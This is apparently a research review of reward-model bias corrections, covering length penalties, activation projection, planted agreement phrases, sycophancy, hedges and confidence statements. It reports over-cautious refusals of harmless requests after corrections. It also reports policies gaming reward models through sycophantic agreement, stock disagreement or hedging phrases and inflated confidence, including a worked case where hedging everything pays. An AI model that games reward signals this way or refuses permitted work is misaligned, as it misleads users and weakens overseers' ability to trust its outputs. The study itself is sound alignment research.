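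The table gives the AlpacaEval results for each reward model. A language-model judge compared the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before. The win rates are adjusted for length, and 50% means no change in quality.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
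| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration left all four newer reward models (the fifth, DeBERTa, is older and has a different architecture) with a preference for shorter answers. In three of the four, this preference was stronger than the original length preference. On the mathematics problems, the calibration erred in the opposite direction, leaving all five models with a preference for longer answers. The AllenAI model's share of correct choices on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

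Projection did better, moving the within-prompt correlation towards zero for every model on AlpacaEval and raising the win rate for four of the five. The three Skywork models each gained less than two points, and their accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. Projection made the choices clearly worse for the AllenAI model, which already tended to score short answers slightly higher.

The comparison needs some caution because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, which report the same results, and were testing their own method against a rival's. They also left the calibration at its default strength. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, calibration raised scores on the RewardBench audit by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models, and policies trained on the calibrated rewards improved. The re-test shows that a near-zero bias on pooled answers is a poor guide to which answer a reward model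 will choose, but not that calibration usually fails. It cannot show substitution, because the researchers did not track other features of the chosen answers.

A similar gap appears in training without a separate reward model. In 2024, Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Researchers can still calculate the reward that such a policy implicitly assigns to any answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that the penalty shortened the policies' answers, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on those answers.

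Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, many of them aimed at length. Counting their own re-tests, they found that quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. Twelve others reported better answers from the corrected policy, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on answer quality. Some of the successes look solid. In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a policy with a length-corrected reward model. Human raters preferred that policy about 57% of the time, and its answers were shorter. But none of the 30 works tracked enough other features to rule out a new bias, and none measured the trained policy's confidence, so the review doesn't show how often substitution happens.

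### From favouring long answers to penalising them

A correction can also reverse a reward model's bias instead of removing it. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K problems, whose answers can be made longer without becoming wrong. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rank the correct one above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it is padded.

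| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the well-known bias toward longer solutions. It does no better than chance at scoring the correct solution higher when neither is padded, but it does so 84% of the time when the correct one is padded. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. The AllenAI model scores a wrong solution above a correct one in 19% of cases when the correct one is short, and in 44% when it is long.

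Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. That explanation is reasonable, but the test compares different models, not the same reward model trained with and without the curation. The padding may also have made the solutions worse to read, which would justify some loss of reward but not ranking them below wrong solutions.

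The reversal does not hold everywhere. On RewardBench2, a broad audit set, the same four newer models give higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These figures pool answers to different prompts, and longer answers may often be better, so they don't contradict the mathematics result. But on AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models also mildly favoured longer answers to the same prompt before any further correction. The same reward model can therefore penalise padding in a mathematical solution and reward length in a reply to a general request. Whether a bias towards agreement is gone may well depend on the task too.

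Length is also partly informative, just as agreement is when the user is right. In 2025, Bu and colleagues found that two existing length corrections more than doubled the reward model's errors on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Their alternative lets the weight on length depend on the prompt. Judged by a language model against the uncorrected policy, the policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons, lost 28% and tied the rest. This was a single run, but it suggests that a correction that keeps the useful part of a feature can do better than one that removes all of it.

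### Refusals that outlast the correction

In 2025, Miao and colleagues re-evaluated a length penalty of the same form on three policies of seven or eight billion parameters, using a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues identified the remaining problem as over-cautious refusals, in which the policy turned down requests it could safely have answered. They gave examples but did not compare how often refusals occurred with and without the penalty, so the penalty may have increased them or merely failed to remove them.

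In a second case, the correction was for style. RM-Bench is an audit set that tests whether length and formatting mislead a reward model. In 2026, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the survey's) reweighted a public preference dataset to improve results on RM-Bench, then retrained a reward model. Accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of harmless requests, in which the helpful answer also had the more favourable style. They traced the fall to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced these pairs' influence, and the new reward model leaned towards short refusals. They did not train a policy with the new reward model, so it isn't known whether a policy would have learned to refuse more.

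Srivastava and colleagues measured refusals in the answers selected by a reward model corrected with their 2026 method, which targets irrelevant features in general rather than length alone. Best-of-N selection with the corrected model returned refusals to harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the uncorrected one, depending on N, and overall answer quality improved.

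A refusal differs from a candour marker because it replaces the answer instead of leaving it unchanged. But both are ways of sounding careful, and refusals show that a corrected system may become more cautious as well as more confident. Lamparth and colleagues saw confidence rise under the same form of penalty that led to refusals in Miao and colleagues' work. The policies and reward models both differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but knowing that a correction targets length is evidently not enough to predict which habit will follow.

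### How length and agreement go together

The theory predicts that removing one feature changes another when the two are correlated in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a correlation between length and agreement in advice given by eight chat models. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers used about 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it endorsed the poster's behaviour. A language model judged 39% of the 14,375 answers to be sycophantic.

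Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 109 to 140), or roughly 20 words, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. The models had also given a separate yes-or-no verdict on each poster, which showed no reliable link with the length of the advice. When the verdict cleared the poster, the advice was 15 characters shorter, with an interval that just includes zero. The verdicts came from separate queries, so they did not always match the advice, and the two measures agreed in only 72% of cases.

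The most likely explanation is that telling people they were wrong takes more words than telling them they were right. If so, a length penalty slightly favours endorsement over criticism, and a correction against agreement should make answers longer. Both effects are inferred from a correlation. The penalty experiment found no significant rise in sycophancy, but it tested whether the policy abandoned correct facts when challenged, not whether it endorsed someone's conduct.

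Other work suggests that sycophancy can go with either shorter or longer answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training models to write more warmly made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 characters to 734, which fits the Reddit result. Beigi and colleagues, also in 2026, linked sycophancy to padding instead. In the reward model they studied, sycophancy and padding exploits produced similar internal activations, and a policy trained to use one also used the other more. Lamparth and colleagues describe both findings. Sycophantic answers may be short when they simply approve and long when they flatter in detail, so a developer would have to measure the correlation in their own policy's answers.

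### From length to candour markers

These experiments show that a correction can achieve its aim while accuracy falls and another habit becomes more common. None of them measured hedges, stock disagreement phrases or corrective framing, so any prediction about these markers of candour is an inference, and some features of the length experiments make them a poor basis for it.

A length penalty directly penalises candour markers. The opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes up about ten tokens, which at λ = 8 lowers the score by 0.8 points whether or not the doubt is real. A correction against agreement has no such penalty, and may even reward a phrase of disagreement if it helps an answer pass as independent. The Reddit data suggest that such a correction might also make answers longer, which would leave more room for stock phrases. The length experiments could therefore understate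 the risk of candour markers after a correction for agreement.

Confidence grew under the length penalty, and it is close to the opposite of hedging. If reward models generally favour confident answers, a policy that can no longer earn reward by agreeing would gain less from hedges such as "I can't be entirely certain" than from firm-sounding phrases such as "I have to push back on that" or "Many people get this wrong". The same correction could then reduce hedging and increase stock disagreement, and a test that added the two together might find no change.

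The distinction between pooled and within-prompt bias applies almost unchanged to agreement. Suppose developers correct a reward model until it no longer favours agreement on average across a large and varied set of questions. It could still favour agreement in personal disputes and penalise it in arithmetic, with the two errors cancelling in the average. A policy trained on that score would learn to flatter people about their disputes and contradict correct sums. Length corrections erred in opposite directions on two prompt sets, even though a program can measure length without error. Measuring agreement requires a judge or a classifier, which adds its own errors.

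## Reward models corrected against agreement: what the tests measured

Agreement is hard to measure, so several research teams have introduced the bias themselves. They add the fixed phrase "Yes, you are right." to some of the training answers and check whether a corrected reward model still gives higher scores to answers that contain it. Other researchers have tried to correct the bias toward agreement that reward models learn from ordinary preference data. This is closer to what developers need, but the results have been less clear-cut.

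### Planting "Yes, you are right."

*Beyond Reward Hacking* extends the test to a trained policy. Its prompts contain a question followed by an opinion in the form "I think the answer is … but I'm really not sure". The researchers put a phrase of agreement in front of the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20%.

The correction adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows as the scores of answers with the phrase and the scores of answers without it move apart. The unconditional version compares all answers. The conditional version compares winning answers only with winning answers, and losing answers only with losing ones.

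The distinction between the unconditional and conditional penalties matters because answers with the phrase tend to be better in these data. A perfect reward model would give every winning answer 1 point and every losing answer 0. Since 80% of the answers with the phrase are winners, they would average 0.8 points, while the answers without it would average 0.2. The unconditional penalty would punish this model for that gap, even though it comes entirely from quality. The conditional penalty would be zero, because winners average 1 and losers 0 with or without the phrase. Corrections for real agreement have the same problem whenever users are right more than half the time.

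The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the winning answers, mixed with hh-rlhf data, and then trained it with reinforcement learning against each reward model. They sampled 50 answers to every test prompt from each resulting policy and checked them for the phrase. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Reward model | Test prompts counted as sycophantic |
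|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The fall is large, but its meaning depends on how the researchers counted. The paper defines the measure in one sentence as the share of prompts where the phrase appears in any of the 50 answers, and in the next as the share where it appears in all 50. If every answer has the same chance of containing the phrase, a figure of 19.78% means that about 0.4% of answers contain it on the "any" reading and about 97% on the "all" reading. Real policies vary from prompt to prompt, which could bring the two readings closer together, but the table doesn't show how often a user would see the phrase.

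The table also lacks a figure for the policy before reinforcement learning. That policy had already learned the phrase from winning answers, 80% of which contained it. A reward model that neither rewarded nor penalised the phrase should leave the rate roughly where it started. If the starting rate was near 80%, the "any" reading implies that the corrected reward model penalised the phrase, and the "all" reading implies that it still rewarded it.

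The prompt template is also odd in that the user always names the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true whenever it opens a winning answer. Training with the ordinary reward model therefore produced a stock way of confirming something true, which is progressive agreement. The experiment tests whether a reward model can learn to disregard a phrase, but it provides little evidence about siding with people who are mistaken.

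The results for this test don't include the accuracy of the trained policies' answers or a count of hedges or disagreement phrases. Accuracy would have been worth checking because the conditional penalty did not always improve it in another of the paper's experiments, where the researchers had tied a review topic to a positive rating. The penalty reduced that bias in most cases. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic rose from about 70% to 99% for restaurant reviews, but fell from about 74% to 58% for film reviews.

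### Users who are sometimes wrong

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, added the same phrase to data where some users are mistaken and the correct answer is always preferred. The phrase opens the correct answer 80% of the time when the user is right, and the incorrect answer 20% of the time when the user is wrong.

Their correction starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the text from them. Training sorts the numbers into those that vary with the phrase and those that don't, and the reward model receives only the second group. The researchers then tested the reward model on data in which the phrase was a worse guide to the right answer, lowering the 80% in steps to 10%. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at its worst setting, averaged over eight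 runs.

| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder method | 0.63 |
| Penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 0.54 |
| Random scores | 0.49 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 |

The test also included a clean reward model, trained on the same data without the phrase, for comparison. The model corrected with the autoencoder method stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's accuracy at every setting, while the ordinary reward model was sometimes more than 0.15 away. These figures imply that the clean model's accuracy was at most about 0.68 at the setting where the corrected model did worst. All the reward models in this test were built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and were poor at judging truth to begin with. The correction recovered most of the accuracy they lost to the phrase, which was not much in absolute terms.

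The guarantee in the paper's title is a theorem. It shows that under certain assumptions, chiefly that the unwanted features vary enough with the phrase, the method can recover everything in a text that is statistically independent of the phrase. A candour marker such as a hedge is independent if it is equally common in answers with and without "Yes, you are right." The method would then treat the hedge as a wanted feature, and the reward model could still reward it.

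A second theorem covers biases that nobody has named. It assumes several raters with different tastes, and the method keeps only the features that influence all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish an irrelevant feature every rater responds to from a relevant one. If all the raters liked "I have to push back on that", the method would preserve that preference. The experiments on text cover only named biases, and they don't train a policy on the reward model's scores or test candour markers.

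### A correction that may lean the other way

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* presents a method called DIR and tests it on a much stronger reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DIR trains a small second network to predict, from the reward model's internal activations, which answer in a pair contains the phrase. At the same time, it trains the reward model to predict preferences while minimizing the information about the phrase that the second network can find in those activations.

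The researchers planted the phrase in 20, 40 or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset. Within those pairs it opened the winning answer 30, 50 or 70% of the time. They then measured accuracy on untouched test pairs and on pairs whose losing answer began with the phrase. A reward model that ignores the phrase should do equally well on both. These are the results with the phrase in 80% of the training pairs:

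| How often the phrase opened the winning answer | Ordinary, untouched pairs | Ordinary, phrase on losing answer | DIR, untouched pairs | DIR, phrase on losing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

In the bottom row, the correction works as intended. The phrase lowers the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 6.7 points and the corrected model's by only one point. The middle row is more puzzling. The phrase did not predict the winning answer in training, and it barely affects the ordinary reward model. But the corrected model is 4.1 points more accurate when the losing answer contains the phrase, as if it had learned to penalize the phrase. In the top row, the phrase mostly opened losing answers, so some penalty is expected from the training data. DIR halved this effect, but when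 the phrase appeared in 40% of pairs, DIR increased it from 2.9 points to 6.5.

Gaps of a point or two mean little here, because the table of results has no error bars and the overall accuracies suggest that the untouched and altered sets may contain different pairs. The test also has a flaw unrelated to sampling error. Because the phrase appears only on losing answers, a reward model that penalises it gets a better score than one that ignores it. Developers who relied on this test could mistake a penalty on agreement for robustness, and a policy trained on that reward model's scores might then learn to disagree reflexively. Adding the phrase to winning answers as well would show whether a reward model penalises the phrase or ignores it.

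The same paper comes closest to measuring how a correction for agreement interacts with another bias. In a further experiment, the researchers applied DIR to length and the planted phrase together. In the table below, the third column gives the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench, the audit set for style, and the fourth gives accuracy when the losing answer contains the phrase.

| Pairs with the phrase | Correction | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy, phrase on losing answer |
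|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| 40% | Length only | 0.42 | – |
| 40% | Phrase only | – | 88.6% |
| 40% | Both | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| 80% | None | 0.47 | 79.7% |
| 80% | Length only | 0.41 | – |
| 80% | Phrase only | – | 86.2% |
| 80% | Both | 0.42 | 85.1% |

Correcting for both length and the phrase reduced both biases, and accuracy on RM-Bench was higher than with the length correction alone. But each correction was less effective when combined with the other than on its own. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, adding the length correction erased 4.2 of the 6 points that the phrase correction had gained. The published comparison doesn't include the length correlation after correcting only for the phrase. A rise in that correlation would mean that the reward model had exchanged one bias for another.

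### What a missing phrase leaves open

The planted-phrase experiments show that a reward model can stop rewarding a phrase, but not what it rewards instead. A policy that stops opening with "Yes, you are right." might go straight to the answer, switch to "That's correct", or begin with "Many people get this wrong". A count of the planted phrase would be zero in all three cases. The policies in *Beyond Reward Hacking* wrote 50 answers to every test prompt, so counting other openings would have taken little extra work.

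A planted phrase is also a narrower target than real agreement, and it may not express agreement at all. An answer can open with "Yes, you are right." and then contradict the user. In HelpSteer3, the researchers added the phrase at random, so it is often unrelated to anything the user claimed.

Planting a phrase lets researchers train an uncorrupted reward model on otherwise identical pairs, as Ng and colleagues did, because they have the data from before the phrase went in. Work on natural agreement lacks this comparison, since nobody has a version of hh-rlhf labelled by the same raters with their liking for agreement removed. A clean model would be just as useful for studying candour markers. If the corrected reward model rewarded "I have to push back on that" more than the clean one did, the correction would be the likely cause. If both rewarded it equally, the preference would have come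 from the original data. Without the clean model, a preference for disagreement phrases could come from either the correction or the original data.

This is a good reason to keep using planted phrases, and it answers much of the objection that they are artificial. The existing experiments lack only the extra measurement. However, a clean model should not be the standard for a good one. In DIR's separate test on formatting, a reward model trained without the planted pairs was almost neutral towards bold text and lists, but it was about 4 to 8 points less accurate than the corrupted model on each part of RewardBench.

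### Penalising natural agreement

Papadatos and Freedman made an early attempt to correct agreement that nobody had deliberately introduced. They reported that several open models became less sycophantic when optimised for the reward minus their classifier's penalty, R − λS. This is evidence about behaviour as well as scores, and most of the later corrections lack evidence about behaviour. It does not show what the models did instead of flattering, and a classifier that learns what sycophancy usually sounds like can be exploited in the way Shapira and colleagues warn about.

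Activation projection, the later method of Fein and colleagues, is a close relative. Suppose that the reward model's final layer has weights w, so that an answer with activations h scores w·h, and that agreement corresponds to a direction p of length 1. Taking out the component along p changes the score to

w·(h − (p·h)p) = w·h − (w·p)(p·h)

Projection subtracts from the score a penalty on p·h, which measures how far the answer lies along the agreement direction. If the older method's classifier also measures p·h, projection is the same as that method with λ set to w·p, the value at which moving along p no longer changes the score. A larger λ would make the reward model penalise agreement.

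Fein and colleagues tried projection on their five reward models, with questions from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics that each model judged correctly when the user expressed no view. The user's suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Before any correction, the reward models sided with the user at these rates:

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
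| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Each reward model had already judged these questions correctly without the user's suggestion, so a model that ignored the user would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model seems to strongly favour whatever answer the user suggests. But DeBERTa favoured the right answer in only 60% of cases when the user had just named it, so the added sentence seems to have made its judgements less accurate in general. Some of its agreement with mistaken users may therefore be error rather than a tendency to favour the user's answer.

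Fein and colleagues could not use projection to correct for agreement without losing some useful agreement or making something else worse. Projection had worked reasonably well for length, the position of an answer in a list and expressions of uncertainty. They conclude that agreement is "co-linear with useful signals", meaning that the direction in the reward model that separates agreeing answers from others also carries information the model needs to score well.

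The choice of questions supports this reading. A reward model that ignored the user would get a perfect result on both useful and harmful agreement, so the two don't have to fall together. If removing the direction makes a reward model less likely to favour a right answer that the user has endorsed, it has probably removed something besides deference to the user. Alternatively, agreement may occupy several directions, so that removing one leaves the rest. That would explain why harmful agreement persisted, but not why useful agreement fell.

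A small example with invented numbers shows what entanglement would do. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the reward model scores answers by the first alone, so w = (1, 0). Being correct adds (1, 0) to an answer's activations. Agreeing with the user adds (0.6, 0.8), which is also the direction p. A stock disagreement phrase adds (0, −0.625), which points partly away from agreement. The table shows how many points each adds to an answer's score as the penalty grows.

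| Penalty λ | Being correct | Agreeing with the user | Disagreement phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 (projection) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

This reward model was built to reward only correctness. Agreement gets 0.6 points because its direction overlaps with that of correctness. Projection removes those points, but it also removes more than a third of the reward for being correct. It creates a reward for the disagreement phrase, which got none before, because subtracting agreement adds points to anything that lies in the opposite direction. The correction therefore changes the reward for the marker itself, unlike in the earlier three-feature example, where deleting agreement left the reward model's weight on markers unchanged and the policy moved towards them anyway.

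Whether real reward models behave like this depends on the angle between their directions for agreement and for disagreement phrases, which the experiments on agreement did not measure. Fein and colleagues could easily test this because they already have a direction for hedging in the same five reward models. They could compare it with the direction for agreement, or remove agreement and see whether hedged answers score higher. They suggest, as a plausible explanation rather than a finding, that complex biases may resist linear correction because irrelevant features are correlated with quality and with one another, so correcting along one direction tends to redirect the bias. Their test of agreement covers only questions with a verifiable answer, which leaves out flattery about a person's work or conduct.

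### Flattery and vagueness

When agreement no longer earns reward, a policy is likely to give vaguer answers. If a user asserts something false, an answer such as "There are many factors to consider, and views differ" neither endorses nor corrects the claim. Vagueness isn't a candour marker because, like a refusal, it changes the answer itself, but it can look like modesty.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied flattery and vagueness along with three other features, length, list-like structure and jargon. For each feature, they checked whether reward models and people chose the original answer or a version rewritten to exaggerate that feature. The reward models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of cases. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences in the training data (−0.12) but positively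 with the scores of a strong reward model (+0.36).

Retraining a reward model on counterfactual pairs reduced its average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench held steady. The method therefore reduces these biases without an obvious loss of general quality, although the retrained models still disagreed with people on about a third of the pairs.

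These averages can't show whether correcting flattery affected vagueness, or the reverse, because the average across five features can fall even if one of them rises. To find out, researchers would have to retrain a reward model on the flattery pairs alone and test it on the vagueness pairs, then do the same with the pairs swapped. Training on both at once gives some protection, because a reward model that has seen vague answers lose is less likely to reward them once it stops rewarding flattery. But this protection covers only the features included in training, and the five don't include stock disagreement phrases or corrective framing.

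## How reward models score hedges, confidence and corrective phrases

A policy gains from faking a candour marker only if the marker raises the score of an otherwise unchanged answer. Researchers can measure this by scoring the same answer with and without the marker. Several teams have done so for hedges and statements of confidence, and the two get very different scores.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

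Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on four benchmarks with known answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a selection of tasks from BigBench, and PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are meant to be believable. They put each answer into two templates. The plain one reads "The answer is…" and the hedged one "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A reward model that can judge the question should, they argue, score the four possible answers in this order:

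plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

On this view, a hedge should lower the score of a right answer, because it makes the answer less useful, and raise the score of a wrong one, because it warns the user. In practice, hedging lowered the scores of both. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only about 5% of the time. All five models favoured unhedged wrong answers overall. The only exception on a single benchmark was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher in 62.6% of cases, compared with 5.6% on the mathematics problems.

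The penalty for hedging often outweighed correctness. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the mathematics problems, all five models scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged right one more than half the time.

Some of this penalty may be for length rather than doubt. The hedged template is seven words longer than the plain one, and the newer models in this group also give lower scores to padded mathematical solutions. Testing a neutral opening of the same length would separate the two effects.

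*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar pattern in the same DeBERTa reward model, using questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. But the researchers scored the openings alone, without a city, so these figures don't show how much a hedge lowers a complete answer's score. With complete answers, DeBERTa had the smallest penalty of the five models.

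A reward model trained on accurate data could still learn to penalise hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors by language models, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A reward model that cannot check an answer would therefore do slightly better by marking hedges down. But the signal is weak, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and in random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one sounded less certain only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The signal also gives no reason to score a hedged wrong answer below an unhedged wrong one.

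### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues then used activation projection to remove the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored the hedged version of an answer above the plain one, before and after the removal. The figures are simple averages over the four benchmarks. A question counts as judged correctly if the reward model picked the right answer when no answer contained a hedge.

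| Reward model | Right answer, question judged correctly | Right answer, question misjudged | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 30% → 41% | 46% → 60% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1% → 37% | 9% → 61% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3% → 32% | 9% → 52% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5% → 28% | 26% → 67% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% → 35% | 6% → 61% | 5% → 60% |

Hedging a right answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, but that penalty almost disappeared. The effect now ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain.

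After the correction, hedges win more often where the reward model is mistaken, but the odds show little sign of better calibration. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap in the hedged version's win rate between misjudged and correctly judged questions grew from 4 percentage points to 26. Win rates close to zero leave little room for a gap, so odds give a fairer comparison. The odds that the hedged version would win were 2.8 times as high on misjudged questions as on correctly judged ones before the correction, and 2.9 times as high afterwards. The ratio also changed little for DeBERTa (2.0 to 2.2) and Skywork-Qwen-8B (2.6 to 2.3), and it fell for AllenAI-Llama-8B (6.3 to 5.1) and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (8.2 to 2.7).

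These ratios are rough because they come from averages over very different benchmarks, but they suggest that the correction did not make the reward models better at distinguishing appropriate hedges from inappropriate ones. The models already made some distinction before the correction, but they penalized hedges so heavily that it seldom changed which version scored higher.

Lifting the penalty also creates a small opening for a policy that hedges everything. With Skywork-Llama-8B, a hedge now wins on 35% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of the policy's answers are right, hedging all of them wins more often than not when

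0.35p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.5

which means when p is below 0.4. (The sum assumes that the reward model judges the right answers correctly; any misjudgements would raise the threshold.) Before the correction, indiscriminate hedging lost at every level of accuracy. Afterwards it can pay on hard questions, even if the policy has no idea which of its answers are wrong.

Results on more general data are harder to interpret as better calibration. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench2 in which the correction changed the reward model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers chosen after the correction averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those chosen before it. Accuracy on RewardBench2 changed by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models, so the corrected models had switched to answers that sounded less certain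 without choosing better answers overall. GPT-5.1 did not assess whether the uncertainty was justified.

The correction also changed the scale of the scores. For one of the Skywork models, the average gap between winning and losing answers on RewardBench2 fell from 20.22 points to 5.23. A developer who kept the same β would then be holding the policy almost four times as tightly to its starting point, which could hide a new reward for hedging until someone lowered β. Fein and colleagues tried best-of-N selection only with their length correction, so there is no evidence yet on how a policy would respond to this correction.

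Training data can also move a reward model towards hedges, much as in the earlier example of the taught phrase. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful advice, included a control model trained on pairs whose winning answers were longer and more hedged. On new pairs, the correlation between the control model's score margin and the difference in hedge words was 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the model it started from. The rise may not be a response to hedges themselves, because the winning answers also differed in other ways. For example, in 41% of the pairs only the winner had an exclamation mark.

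Hedges help users only when they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers hedged only the turns of a joint task in which the speaker was wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct turns did not change significantly. When an automatic estimate of uncertainty decided where to hedge, misplaced hedges made people rate the content as less correct, and acceptance of the errors it missed rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. A policy that hedges at random would have the drawbacks of hedging and little of the benefit.

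### Statements of confidence

A policy can also state its confidence outright. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, after an instruction explaining the scale from 0 to 10. They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and one with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the more confident copy, for both winning and losing answers. When the losing answer claimed high confidence and the winning answer low, the models preferred the losing answer much more often than they had without the added lines.

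This is a clear case of reward for sounding sure, but it compares high confidence with low, so it does not show that stating high confidence scores better than giving no confidence level. Leng and colleagues also compared publicly available language models before and after preference training. The trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale. That is consistent with the reward models' preference, although these language models had not been trained on the reward models in the test.

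Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded whether the reward model picked the right answer and which label it scored highest when attached to that answer. A well-calibrated reward model should score "high" highest on the questions it gets right and "low" highest on those it gets wrong, so the two records should correlate. They then projected out the directions for the three labels at different strengths, written α. A strength of 1 removes the whole component along each direction, 0.5 removes half of it, and 1.5 reverses it at half its original size.

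| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At full strength, the correction more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and made it the best calibrated of the five. A further half step eliminated the gain, perhaps because past α = 1 the correction penalises what it was supposed to make neutral. A reward model that always favours either "low" or "high" would have a correlation near zero. The correlations alone can't confirm this explanation.

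For the two models built on Llama, even full removal went too far, cutting correlations of 0.271 and 0.350 by more than half. These models already linked confidence to correctness fairly well, so removing the direction also removed useful information. No single removal strength suits all five models, and finding the right one requires questions with known answers, which a developer correcting for flattery about a user's essay or marriage would not have.

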